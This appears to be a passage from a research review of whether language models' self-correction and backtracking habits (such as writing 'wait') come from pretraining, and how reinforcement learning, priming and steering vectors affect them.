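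Before any reinforcement learning, the OLMo-3 base model was somewhat more likely to write "wait" after a faulty step than after a correct one. But it had seen thinking traces in mid-training, so it may have learned the association there.

### When a language model does the judging

Counting a word requires no judgment about what the model is doing, but it can't measure revision itself. Many studies instead ask a language model to identify the behaviour, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did with GPT-4o. Kou and colleagues checked this practice on 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training agreed on a label for each sentence without knowing which model had written it.

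Human annotators found that the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% after zero-RL. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main automated judge, the measured share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. With a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, close to the human result. The sample is small, and the interval around the annotators' 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, but the two automated judges differ on whether revision became more or less common over the same training run.

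Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge that got the direction wrong, agreed with the annotators reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.64. But it marked far too many revisions in the base model's text and about the right number in the trained model's, which turned a rise into a fall. Kappa pools errors from both checkpoints, whereas measuring a trend accurately requires the errors to be similar in each. A good overall agreement score, such as the 0.79 that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reported, therefore does not guarantee that a trend across training is real or that a flat line means nothing changed.

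The same problem affected an experiment on what the word does. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and asked the judge whether the model went on to revise it. In Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes "wait" unprompted, "Wait," raised the judged revision rate by 36.2 percentage points more than "Next," did. But in 40 sampled continuations, the judge caught only 26.8% of the revisions that annotators saw, so the increase doesn't establish that the word elicits revision. A rule that looked for changed numbers found no effect, but it was even less reliable, and a third model confirmed only 5 of the 50 changes it flagged. The paper calls the experiment inconclusive.

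### Planted errors during pretraining

A cleaner way to study what "wait" elicits is to check whether the model then reaches the right answer. Researchers at the company Essential AI did this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), working mainly with OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3. They used 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2 is useful here because it rarely writes "wait" itself. Kou and colleagues measured 0.16 uses per 1,000 tokens in its 7-billion-parameter base model, about a thirtieth of the rate in OLMo-3's.

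The researchers started from questions with correct worked solutions, either from existing datasets or written by GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. For most tasks, they had one of those models introduce small errors, such as an arithmetic slip or a faulty inference, that led to a wrong answer. They checked that the text did not reveal that it was meant to mislead, appended "Wait," and had a checkpoint continue. Two of the six task sets covered grade-school maths, two covered the inputs and outputs of short Python programs, and the other two covered mixed reasoning puzzles and trivia.

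Even early checkpoints sometimes recovered from errors. After 198 billion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model continued one puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." The model recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of six tasks and 40 checkpoints. That is a low bar, since one of the maths sets contains 9,070 items, but the trend over pretraining is more informative. Accuracy after a planted error rose with pretraining compute, and its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76. The rate at which checkpoints openly acknowledged a mistake rose just as steadily on both sets of maths problems.

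Part of the rise in accuracy would happen without any gain in self-correction. The researchers count any correct answer after a planted error as reflection, even if the model never acknowledges the error, so a model that has become better at arithmetic can score higher by ignoring the faulty solution and working out the answer afresh. Correct answers in which the model says that something is wrong are better evidence of self-correction. On the maths problems, these accounted for nearly all the growth, while correct answers without an acknowledgement did not increase.

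An experiment on one of the maths sets separates what the word does from what the model does unprompted. The researchers compared three endings to the faulty solution: nothing, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," fell between the other two and closely followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

where $e$ is how often the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when the text admits the mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$ is its accuracy without a trigger when it acknowledges nothing. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. When the model takes the hint, it does about as well as if it had been told of the error outright, and when it doesn't, the word makes little difference. More pretraining makes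 the model take the hint more often.

However, the hint in the Essential AI experiment is always right because every planted solution contains a mistake. A checkpoint that treated every solution as wrong would therefore acknowledge errors as often as one that could detect them. Kou and colleagues' pairs include correct solutions for this reason, and OLMo-3's base model wrote "wait" after a fifth of those. The Essential AI experiment shows that a base model can often repair a solution when given a hint that it is wrong, but provides much less evidence that the model can tell which solutions need repair.

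Results were weaker when checkpoints had to correct their own errors. For this test the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong, which left as few as 41 in one set. Checkpoints corrected at least one answer in 154 of the 240 combinations. The paper describes this as 64.2% of "task attempts", but it counts combinations, so the share of attempts that succeeded could be far lower. As compute grew, checkpoints acknowledged errors more often on every task (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), but accuracy rose less consistently (0.09 to 0.69). The models seem to learn to acknowledge mistakes before they learn to fix them.

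*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to count acknowledged errors, and the researchers checked it against human labels on 120 questions from each of three tasks. At least 95% of the acknowledgements it identified were real, but it missed 24% to 39% of the actual ones, depending on the task. The paper therefore probably understates how often reflection occurs. Its trends also depend on DeepSeek-V3 missing a similar share at every stage of pretraining, which the figures by task don't show.

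### Why Qwen2.5 seems to reflect in one study and not in another

Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models reflect more than any others they tested, and Kou and colleagues found that the same family almost never writes "wait". Much of the apparent conflict comes from measurement:

| | Liu and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Fifteen terms such as "recheck", "double-check" and "check again", but not "wait" | "Wait" in any spelling, with separate counts for other openers |
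| Prompt | The template that best got each model to answer | The template from each model's own training series |
| Sampling | Ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, eight responses at each | Temperature 1 for base models, two to eight responses |
| Unit | Questions where at least one of eight responses reflects | Occurrences per 1,000 tokens |

The two studies disagree mostly because they use different word lists. "Check again", "double-check" and "recheck" are among the phrases Liu and colleagues found most often in Qwen2.5. A model that writes "let me recheck the calculation" but never "wait" would count as reflecting in their study and have a rate of zero in the other.

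Counting in different units widens the gap. Suppose a base model writes one reflective phrase in every 50 responses, and a response averages 600 tokens. That is one phrase in 30,000 tokens, or 0.033 per 1,000, which is below Kou and colleagues' threshold. Yet with eight responses to each question, about 15% of questions would have at least one reflective response, as in the earlier calculation. The same output could therefore support the claim that the model reflects on 75 of 500 questions or the claim that it lacks the habit.

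The prompt can change how often a model writes "wait" more than training does. OLMo-3's base model writes it about five times per 1,000 tokens on competition maths, but only 0.03 times on a set of science and engineering questions where the prompt opens with five worked examples. The subject differs too, but even before reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 Think, a version trained on traces, wrote "wait" 1.61 times per 1,000 tokens with the same examples in its prompt. The effect of temperature depends on the model. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, models wrote more reflective phrases at higher temperatures. In the final OLMo-3 zero-RL model, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the rate of "wait" from about 12 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of responses at the lower temperature hit the length limit. Comparing rates between studies that used different prompts or temperatures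 is therefore not very informative.

A published example doesn't show how often a model writes "wait". The paper on DAPO, the zero-RL method used for one of the Qwen2.5-32B models above, includes a passage in which "wait a moment" emerged during training. Kou and colleagues found that the released model writes "wait" less than once in 100,000 tokens, so the passage is an isolated case.

### Base models that have seen thinking models' output

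Newer base models often write "wait" before any reasoning training. The rate is 4.95 per 1,000 tokens in MiMo-7B-Base and 4.18 in SmolLM3-3B-Base. Kou and colleagues report that the pretraining data of both models included reasoning data. All four Qwen3.5 base models they measured also use the word, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96. Reflection in one of these models may not come from pretraining on human text, because the model could have copied the habit from an earlier thinking model's traces.

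The problem isn't limited to the word "wait". Thousands of thinking traces in mid-training also give a model examples of where a trained model abandoned an approach, checked a result or set a subgoal. Zero-RL on that base model may then appear to discover these behaviours, or to select ones that were "already there", even though distillation had happened before the base model was released. OLMo-3's developers included thinking traces in mid-training to prepare the model for zero-RL.

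Older models are therefore better evidence of what ordinary pretraining can do. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model dates from November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1 with readable reasoning. The Essential AI researchers were surprised by how often this model, trained on ordinary web text, acknowledged and corrected its own mistakes. It rarely wrote "wait" on its own, but when they inserted the word after a mistake, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The model thus had some ability to correct errors before it had the habit of looking for them. Qwen2.5 also seems to do some rechecking without writing "wait", although its pretraining data is less well documented.

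This evidence doesn't establish how much the reasoning traces contributed in any particular model. Kou and colleagues can identify the training stage in which a model starts writing "wait", but not the individual documents responsible, and the models they compare differ in both data and training recipe. A direct test would compare two base models with the same mid-training, except that one saw reasoning traces and the other saw the same mathematics in ordinary worked solutions.

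## Do a base model's habits decide whether reinforcement learning works?

Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of about the same size on the same number game, and Qwen-2.5-3B finished with about twice the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing attempts, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers suspected that this explained the gap, so they taught Llama these habits and repeated the training.

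### Two models and one game

The game was Countdown, with three or four starting numbers in each puzzle. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the reward and credits a response for beating that prediction. GRPO, a simplified version of PPO, compares a response with its group's average instead. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a correct format earned 0.1. Training ran for 250 steps, with four responses per puzzle and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

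Both models began with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses grew much longer and its accuracy started to climb, reaching about 60% by the end. Llama reached about 30% and rarely showed the four behaviours at any stage. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes a similar Countdown run with the same Qwen model, in which verification and backtracking also became more common without being directly rewarded.

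Gandhi and colleagues compared the models before training by having GPT-4o-mini count each behaviour in the models' responses. They chart the counts without giving exact values. Qwen-2.5-3B showed substantially more of all four behaviours than Llama-3.2-3B, and more than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. The larger Llama showed more of them than the smaller one but still seldom backtracked.

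One of their puzzles asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. These two invented solutions begin with the same guess:

| Without backtracking | With backtracking |
|---|---|
| 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 − 25 = 5 |
| 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 20 + 3 = 23 | 20 + 3 = 23, which is too low, so go back to the 5 |
| Answer: (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 | 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 |
| | Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 |

The solution on the left can earn only the format reward. If each complete try has a 5% chance of hitting the target, a model that keeps going for up to four tries succeeds 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. Its arithmetic is no better than that of a model that stops after one try, but it gives reinforcement learning almost four times as many successes to learn from. Countdown also makes it easy to know when to backtrack, because the model only has to compare two numbers, such as 23 and 32. On a proof or an integral,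 it may have no such signal.

One argument is that a base model's starting habits limit what reinforcement learning can do, because the algorithm changes the probability of responses the model has sampled. If a model never backtracks, training can't reward it for backtracking, and if it backtracks only in failed attempts, training makes backtracking rarer. Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories".

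### Giving Llama the habits

The researchers tested this by priming the models with a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each dataset, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles, telling it which behaviours to use and forbidding the others. They kept 1,000 solutions for training and 200 for evaluation, and went through the training set five times. They used seven priming datasets, two of them controls, plus a version of the all-behaviours set that contained only wrong answers.

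| Priming data | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Matches or exceeds Qwen |
| Backtracking only | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and verification | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and subgoal setting | Large improvement |
| Backtracking and backward chaining | Large improvement |
| Empty reasoning | About 30 to 35%, like unprimed Llama |
| Placeholder text as long as the all-behaviours solutions | About 30 to 35%, like unprimed Llama |
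| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with correct answers |

The placeholder control shows that Llama needed to learn more than how to write longer responses. The wrong-answer set shows that it did not need correct solutions to copy. A failed search still demonstrates how to search, and reinforcement learning can then reward the searches that succeed.

When a model was primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, but subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Either of the declining behaviours survived when the priming data paired it with backtracking alone. Priming could also remove a habit, as when Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours after fine-tuning on empty reasoning.

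Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the amount of backtracking in the priming data. They used instruction-tuned models, not base models, and generated solutions by program, so that each contained a set number of wrong turns and returns. Their Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved only 0.4% of them before training. Accuracy after priming and reinforcement learning was:

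| Task and wrong turns per example | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, none | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown, one | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown, three | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, none | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku, five | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |

With the same priming, Llama came close to Qwen on Countdown, which fits the view that the gap between the families comes largely from their starting habits. Priming examples with one wrong turn helped a great deal, while those with three mostly did not. On Arc-1D, an easier puzzle about transforming grids, all three models did best with no backtracking in the priming data, scoring 90% to 94%. Cai and colleagues conclude that the best amount of backtracking rises with the difficulty of the task. The exact amounts are less certain. On Sudoku, Qwen 3B scored zero with both one and ten wrong turns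 per example, which looks more like collapsed training runs than a smooth effect of backtracking.

Reinforcement learning without priming failed on Sudoku. The model never solved a puzzle, so training had no correct solutions to reinforce, and the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for a correctly formatted answer.

### Habits from pretraining

A model learns its habits in pretraining, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to change them at that stage. They first used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to search for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text. Verification and backtracking were infrequent even in these. They then built two datasets from OpenWebMath, one from documents that contained the behaviours and a control from documents with almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers,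 and each set came to 8.3 million tokens.

They continued Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining on either the enriched set or the control set, then ran the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model trained on the enriched set did about as well as Qwen, while the model trained on the control set improved little. This comparison comes close to separating the effect of reasoning traces from the effect of more mathematics, since both sets contain the same amount of mathematical text in the same format.

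The sets also differed because the researchers told the rewriting model to make sure the enriched documents displayed the target behaviours, but gave no such instruction for the control. Llama therefore learned partly from reasoning that a larger Qwen model had written, which makes the experiment resemble distillation. In the priming experiments, the reasoning came from Claude. *SkillFactory* (2025) instead generates the priming data entirely from the base model. Models primed this way verified and retried more than their base, particularly on tasks outside the training domain, whereas reinforcement learning alone did not lead models to use these skills robustly across tasks.

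The interventions by Gandhi and colleagues show that giving a model the behaviours before reinforcement learning makes the reinforcement learning more effective on Countdown. They don't show that Llama already contained the behaviours, because a thousand worked examples may be enough to teach them.

The evidence also comes from only one game, in which success is easy to check, and two models with three billion parameters each. GPT-4o-mini counted the behaviours, and Kou and colleagues found that such counts can get the direction of a trend wrong. Qwen2.5's pretraining data is undisclosed. Gandhi and colleagues write that Qwen "naturally exhibits" these behaviours, but other researchers attribute its reflective habits to extensive synthetic data in pretraining. If they are right, Qwen may already have had something like priming.

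### Ten base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran zero-RL on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, so their results can be used to check whether models with better starting habits improve more. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. They used GPT-4o to label the reasoning behaviours in responses to problems from OlympiadBench, a competition-level test. Their list of behaviours included enumeration (working through all the cases) in place of backward chaining, which was not relevant to the problems. Accuracy in the table is the average over six maths tests.

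| Base model | Labelled behaviours during zero-RL | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Common from the start, little change | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Common from the start, little change | 45.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Subgoal setting rises four- to fivefold | 18.5% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Enumeration and verification rise three- to fourfold | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Enumeration and verification rise three- to fourfold | 11.3% | 29.2% |
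| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rise from near 0% to about 50% of responses | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Rare throughout | 5.3% | 18.6% |

Starting habits alone don't appear to decide the outcome. Mistral-Small-24B showed almost no verification or backtracking before training, yet it gained 22 points, while the two larger Qwen models, which started with more of these habits, gained 15 and 16. Some of the gains may come from the evaluation, because the researchers tested the base models by taking the most probable token at each step and the trained models by sampling at temperature 1. Qwen also had less room to improve on the easier tests. Even so, a base model without visible habits can clearly benefit from zero-RL.

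Reinforcement learning may only have amplified reflection in Mistral, although Zeng and colleagues describe its rise from near zero as reflection emerging from scratch. A near-zero starting rate may be enough for amplification, as it may have been for "wait" in General-Reasoner. With eight responses to each of 1,024 problems at every training step, a behaviour that appears in one response in a thousand would turn up about eight times per step.

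The researchers count the share of responses that contain a behaviour at least once, so longer responses may account for part of the threefold and fourfold rises, as they may for DeepSeek's word counts. DeepSeek-Math's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. If the model verified something in 10% of all 300-token stretches both before and after training, the share of responses with a verification would rise from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%. Length alone is less likely to explain a rise from nearly 0% to 50%. The researchers may also have inflated the counts by prompting GPT-4o, which labelled the responses, to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors".

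The difficulty of the training problems mattered a great deal. Mistral-7B did worse the harder its problems were, and on the hardest set its responses grew longer while its accuracy stayed flat, because it seldom produced an answer that earned a reward. Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, learned least from the easiest problems. The researchers therefore matched difficulty to each model, and gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math the easy set. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B developed verification here while the smaller Llama did not on Countdown.

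Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning could also do harm. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for different numbers of steps, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The average afterwards was 49.6% without fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 steps of it and 34.0% with 4,000. In a related experiment, models fine-tuned on short, correct maths solutions scored higher at first, but then improved less and reached lower rates of verification and enumeration. Short solutions teach a model to go straight to the answer, a habit that limits later learning much as empty reasoning did for Qwen on Countdown.

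### Having the pieces is not enough

These results suggest that reinforcement learning needs successful attempts, and that habits matter because they affect how many the model produces. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to estimate that number before training begins, using two quantities. Full-solution support is the model's chance of producing a complete correct solution within a realistic number of samples, estimated with pass@k. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model carries out each step when told which step to do.

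If both are high, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make existing solutions more frequent, raising pass@1 more than pass@k at large k. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model has trouble combining the steps, and reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally samples a complete solution. If some steps are also missing, the model first needs other training to learn them.

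To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 70412 gives 04127 and then 34127. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and an answer earned the reward only if every intermediate string was correct. Qu fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in six different ways, then trained each version with 150 updates of GRPO, repeating this with three random seeds. Before the GRPO training, Qu sampled 64 answers to each of 150 held-out problems. The ranges below cover the three models.

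| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 2.0 to 9.3% | 17.2 to 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% in both Qwen models, 47.6% in Gemma |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 7.3 to 63.3% | 31.1 to 97.9% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 53.3 to 98.7% | 86.8 to 98.9% |

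After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single held-out problem in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. This implies that a base model might show reasoning behaviours when prompted, such as verifying a result or dropping an approach, but still gain nothing from reinforcement learning if it never combines them into a correct solution.

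Qu gives no principled way to set the cut-offs between the three cases, so the paper has no official hit rate. The simplest rule, that a model improves if and only if its pass@64 was above zero, gets 17 of the 18 combinations of model and fine-tuning right. The exception is Gemma after separate training on F and G, which improved from a pass@64 of zero. This is because the model could already solve some problems before reinforcement learning. In its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. At that rate, a test of 150 problems would contain no solvable problem about 64% of the time (0.997¹⁵⁰). So a model that scores zero on a benchmark may still solve enough training problems for reinforcement learning to start from.

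Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. Models that learned F and then saw 300 mixed sequences scored close to zero on G in isolation, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved under reinforcement learning. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that measuring the separate steps adds anything to measuring complete solutions. The experiments also use short synthetic problems with known steps, whereas a maths problem may have several valid ways to divide it into steps.

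### How many successes does it take?

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) estimate how many successes reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games in an invented puzzle world, so they knew exactly which habits pretraining had supplied. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. In the normal world, the key works four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, only the hammer works. A failed key produces the same message in both worlds.

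The player must decide when to stop trying the key, which makes the game a small model of backtracking. If a fraction $\nu$ of chests have changed, then after $k$ failures the probability that this one has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, $\pi(k)$ is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice above about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches. The scripted player that generated the training games switched with probability $\pi(k)$, and the base models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After GRPO, they chose it 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. The base models could already switch, and reinforcement learning mainly taught them when to do it.

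The researchers then made well-timed switches rarer in the pretraining games. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because using the key still won most games and so kept earning rewards.

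The world had nine test rules, each with its own obstacle and tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch tools on all nine rules, 138 on none and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general skill, switching after the usual tool fails, from its successes with other rules. So the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies only what succeeds applies to the skill, not to each use of it.

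Whether a run takes off, meaning that it learns more than half the rules, depends on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. If no problem repeats and problem $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of success per attempt, then with groups of $N$ attempts the expected number is

$$D = \sum_i \left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right).$$

The number of successful groups matters more than the number of successful attempts because GRPO learns from contrasts within a group, and one winning attempt is enough to provide a contrast. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, one chest in 20 has changed, and each attempt at a changed chest has an invented 2% chance of a winning switch. Both group sizes, 4 and 256, then give about 102 winning attempts. With groups of 4, about 99 of the 1,280 groups at changed chests contain a win. With groups of 256, there are only 20 such groups and nearly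 all contain a win, so $D$ is about 20. In the actual experiments, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

Across 400 runs, one in ten took off when $D$ was about 10, half at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80. The researchers then tried the one-in-232 switch, which no run had learned, with four and eight times the training budget. Of these 20 runs, 15 took off, and their formula gives 15.1. The match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because they had fitted it to all 400 runs, including these 20.

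A harder test was to fit the formula on some training recipes and use it to predict take-off in another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the recipe in twelve ways, including the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, for 910 runs in total. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or problems. But the number of successful groups needed varied. For example, a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The formula predicted new recipes well when they lay between recipes in the fit, but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to this world and this recipe, and is not a reliable estimate for DeepSeek-V3-Base.

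### Large gains without the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues found that zero-RL can greatly raise accuracy in models that almost never write "wait". Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning depends on habits like backtracking, for two reasons.

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Zeng and colleagues found that verification and backtracking became common as they trained Mistral-Small-24B, but Kou and colleagues found less than one "wait" per 100,000 tokens in the resulting model. In one example from after training, the model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility". Zeng and colleagues also tracked seven keywords, including "wait", "recheck" and "try again", during DeepSeek-Math's training. The frequency of these keywords stayed low and flat while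 GPT-4o identified more and more reasoning behaviours in the responses. The researchers read those responses and found that many of the behaviours involved none of the keywords, as when the model recalculated an intermediate result without saying so.

A model may also not need the behaviour to improve. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 64.6% of MATH500 problems before training, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce, many of them presumably straightforward. It can then improve accuracy by making first answers better, as Kang and colleagues observed, or by getting the model to finish and format its answers properly. In Countdown with four to six numbers, however, the untrained model solved 0.4% of puzzles, and a habit of trying again can supply most of the successes that training needs.

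This would explain why habits looked decisive on Countdown and much less so across ten models on maths, but nobody has tested it directly in a natural base model. Testing it would mean estimating, before training, how often each behaviour appears in correct solutions and how often the model succeeds without it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to apply their count to OLMo-3-7B, but could not run reinforcement learning on it because even its final instruction-tuned version won only 60% of games in the normal world, mostly due to invalid actions.

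## Does the base model have an internal signal for backtracking?

Counting words can't show whether a model detects that an approach is failing, so researchers have also looked for a backtracking signal in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. If a base model already has such a signal, reasoning training may only need to teach it to backtrack in response.

### From activations to a steering vector

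A language model processes text in layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and after each layer it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

To find a direction for backtracking, researchers collect reasoning traces, mark the places where the model backtracks, and record the activations there at one layer. The difference-of-means method then subtracts the average activation in a comparison set:

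$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p)$$

Here $D_+$ contains the examples with the behaviour, $D_-$ is the comparison set (often the whole dataset), and $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation for example $p$. For example, suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. If the average is (3, 1) where the model backtracks and (1, 1) overall, the steering vector is (2, 0), because subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets have in common.

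The researchers then let the model write new text and, for each token, add a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (1, 4), and the later layers then process the changed activation. A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely.

Steering with any large vector disturbs a model, so more backtracking after steering does not prove that the vector is a backtracking signal. Researchers need to compare it with a random vector of the same size. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) includes this comparison and also tests steering in the opposite direction. Stronger steering with the original vector steadily increased self-correction, while the random vector generally left it near its usual rate and the opposite vector left it there or lowered it.

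The vector may also just raise the probability of the word "wait". Strong steering can ruin the text too. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* that strengthening some internal features that promote "wait" quickly produced little except the word repeated.

The choice of marked places matters too. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) took 541 places where a keyword search had flagged a small distilled model as reflecting or changing strategy. They restarted the model just before each place and sampled ten continuations. The behaviour recurred in only about one continuation in six, and at 93.3% of the places it did not recur reliably. A vector averaged over all these places therefore includes many where the model happened to write a keyword. They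 then kept only the reliable places and removed some question-specific content from the vector. Subtracting the resulting vector raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for the vector from all the places.

### Steering models that already backtrack

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied difference-of-means steering to three models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o then labelled the behaviours in the models' reasoning, including backtracking, uncertainty estimation (stating how sure the model is) and example testing (trying a case to check a hypothesis).

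For each behaviour, the researchers averaged activations over the labelled passage and the token just before it, to capture both the decision to start the behaviour and the behaviour itself. They excluded early layers where the resulting vectors closely resembled the model's representations of individual tokens. They then used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector at each remaining layer would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest estimated effect. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the Llama model and layers 17 and 29 in the two Qwen models.

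On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty estimation or example testing made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. Vectors for different behaviours mostly pointed in different directions, although those for uncertainty estimation and backtracking were moderately similar, perhaps because a model often expresses doubt before it changes course.

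These results show that steering can turn such behaviours up or down in models that already have them. The researchers compared steered text with unsteered text but not with text steered in a random direction, and they measured how often each behaviour occurred, not whether answers improved. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours and sometimes missed them or marked them where they were absent. All three models had learned from R1's traces, so the directions could have come from that training or from the base models.

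### The same direction in Llama-3.1-8B

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the backtracking direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models over these traces and computed a steering vector from each model's activations. The base model only read the reasoning and did not produce any.

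The researchers also took activations from before the backtracking began. At layer 10, the best vectors came from 13 to 8 tokens before it, usually the start of the previous sentence, and they worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself. In the number puzzle from the first section, this window would fall around "18 − 5 = 13", before the solver has written anything about dropping the multiplication. Layer 10 was also about the best of the 32 layers for steering.

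Ward and colleagues added each vector to each model and measured what share of the words it wrote were "wait" or "hmm".

| Vector computed from | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | Backtracking rises | No backtracking |
| Distilled model's activations | Backtracking rises by a similar amount | No backtracking |

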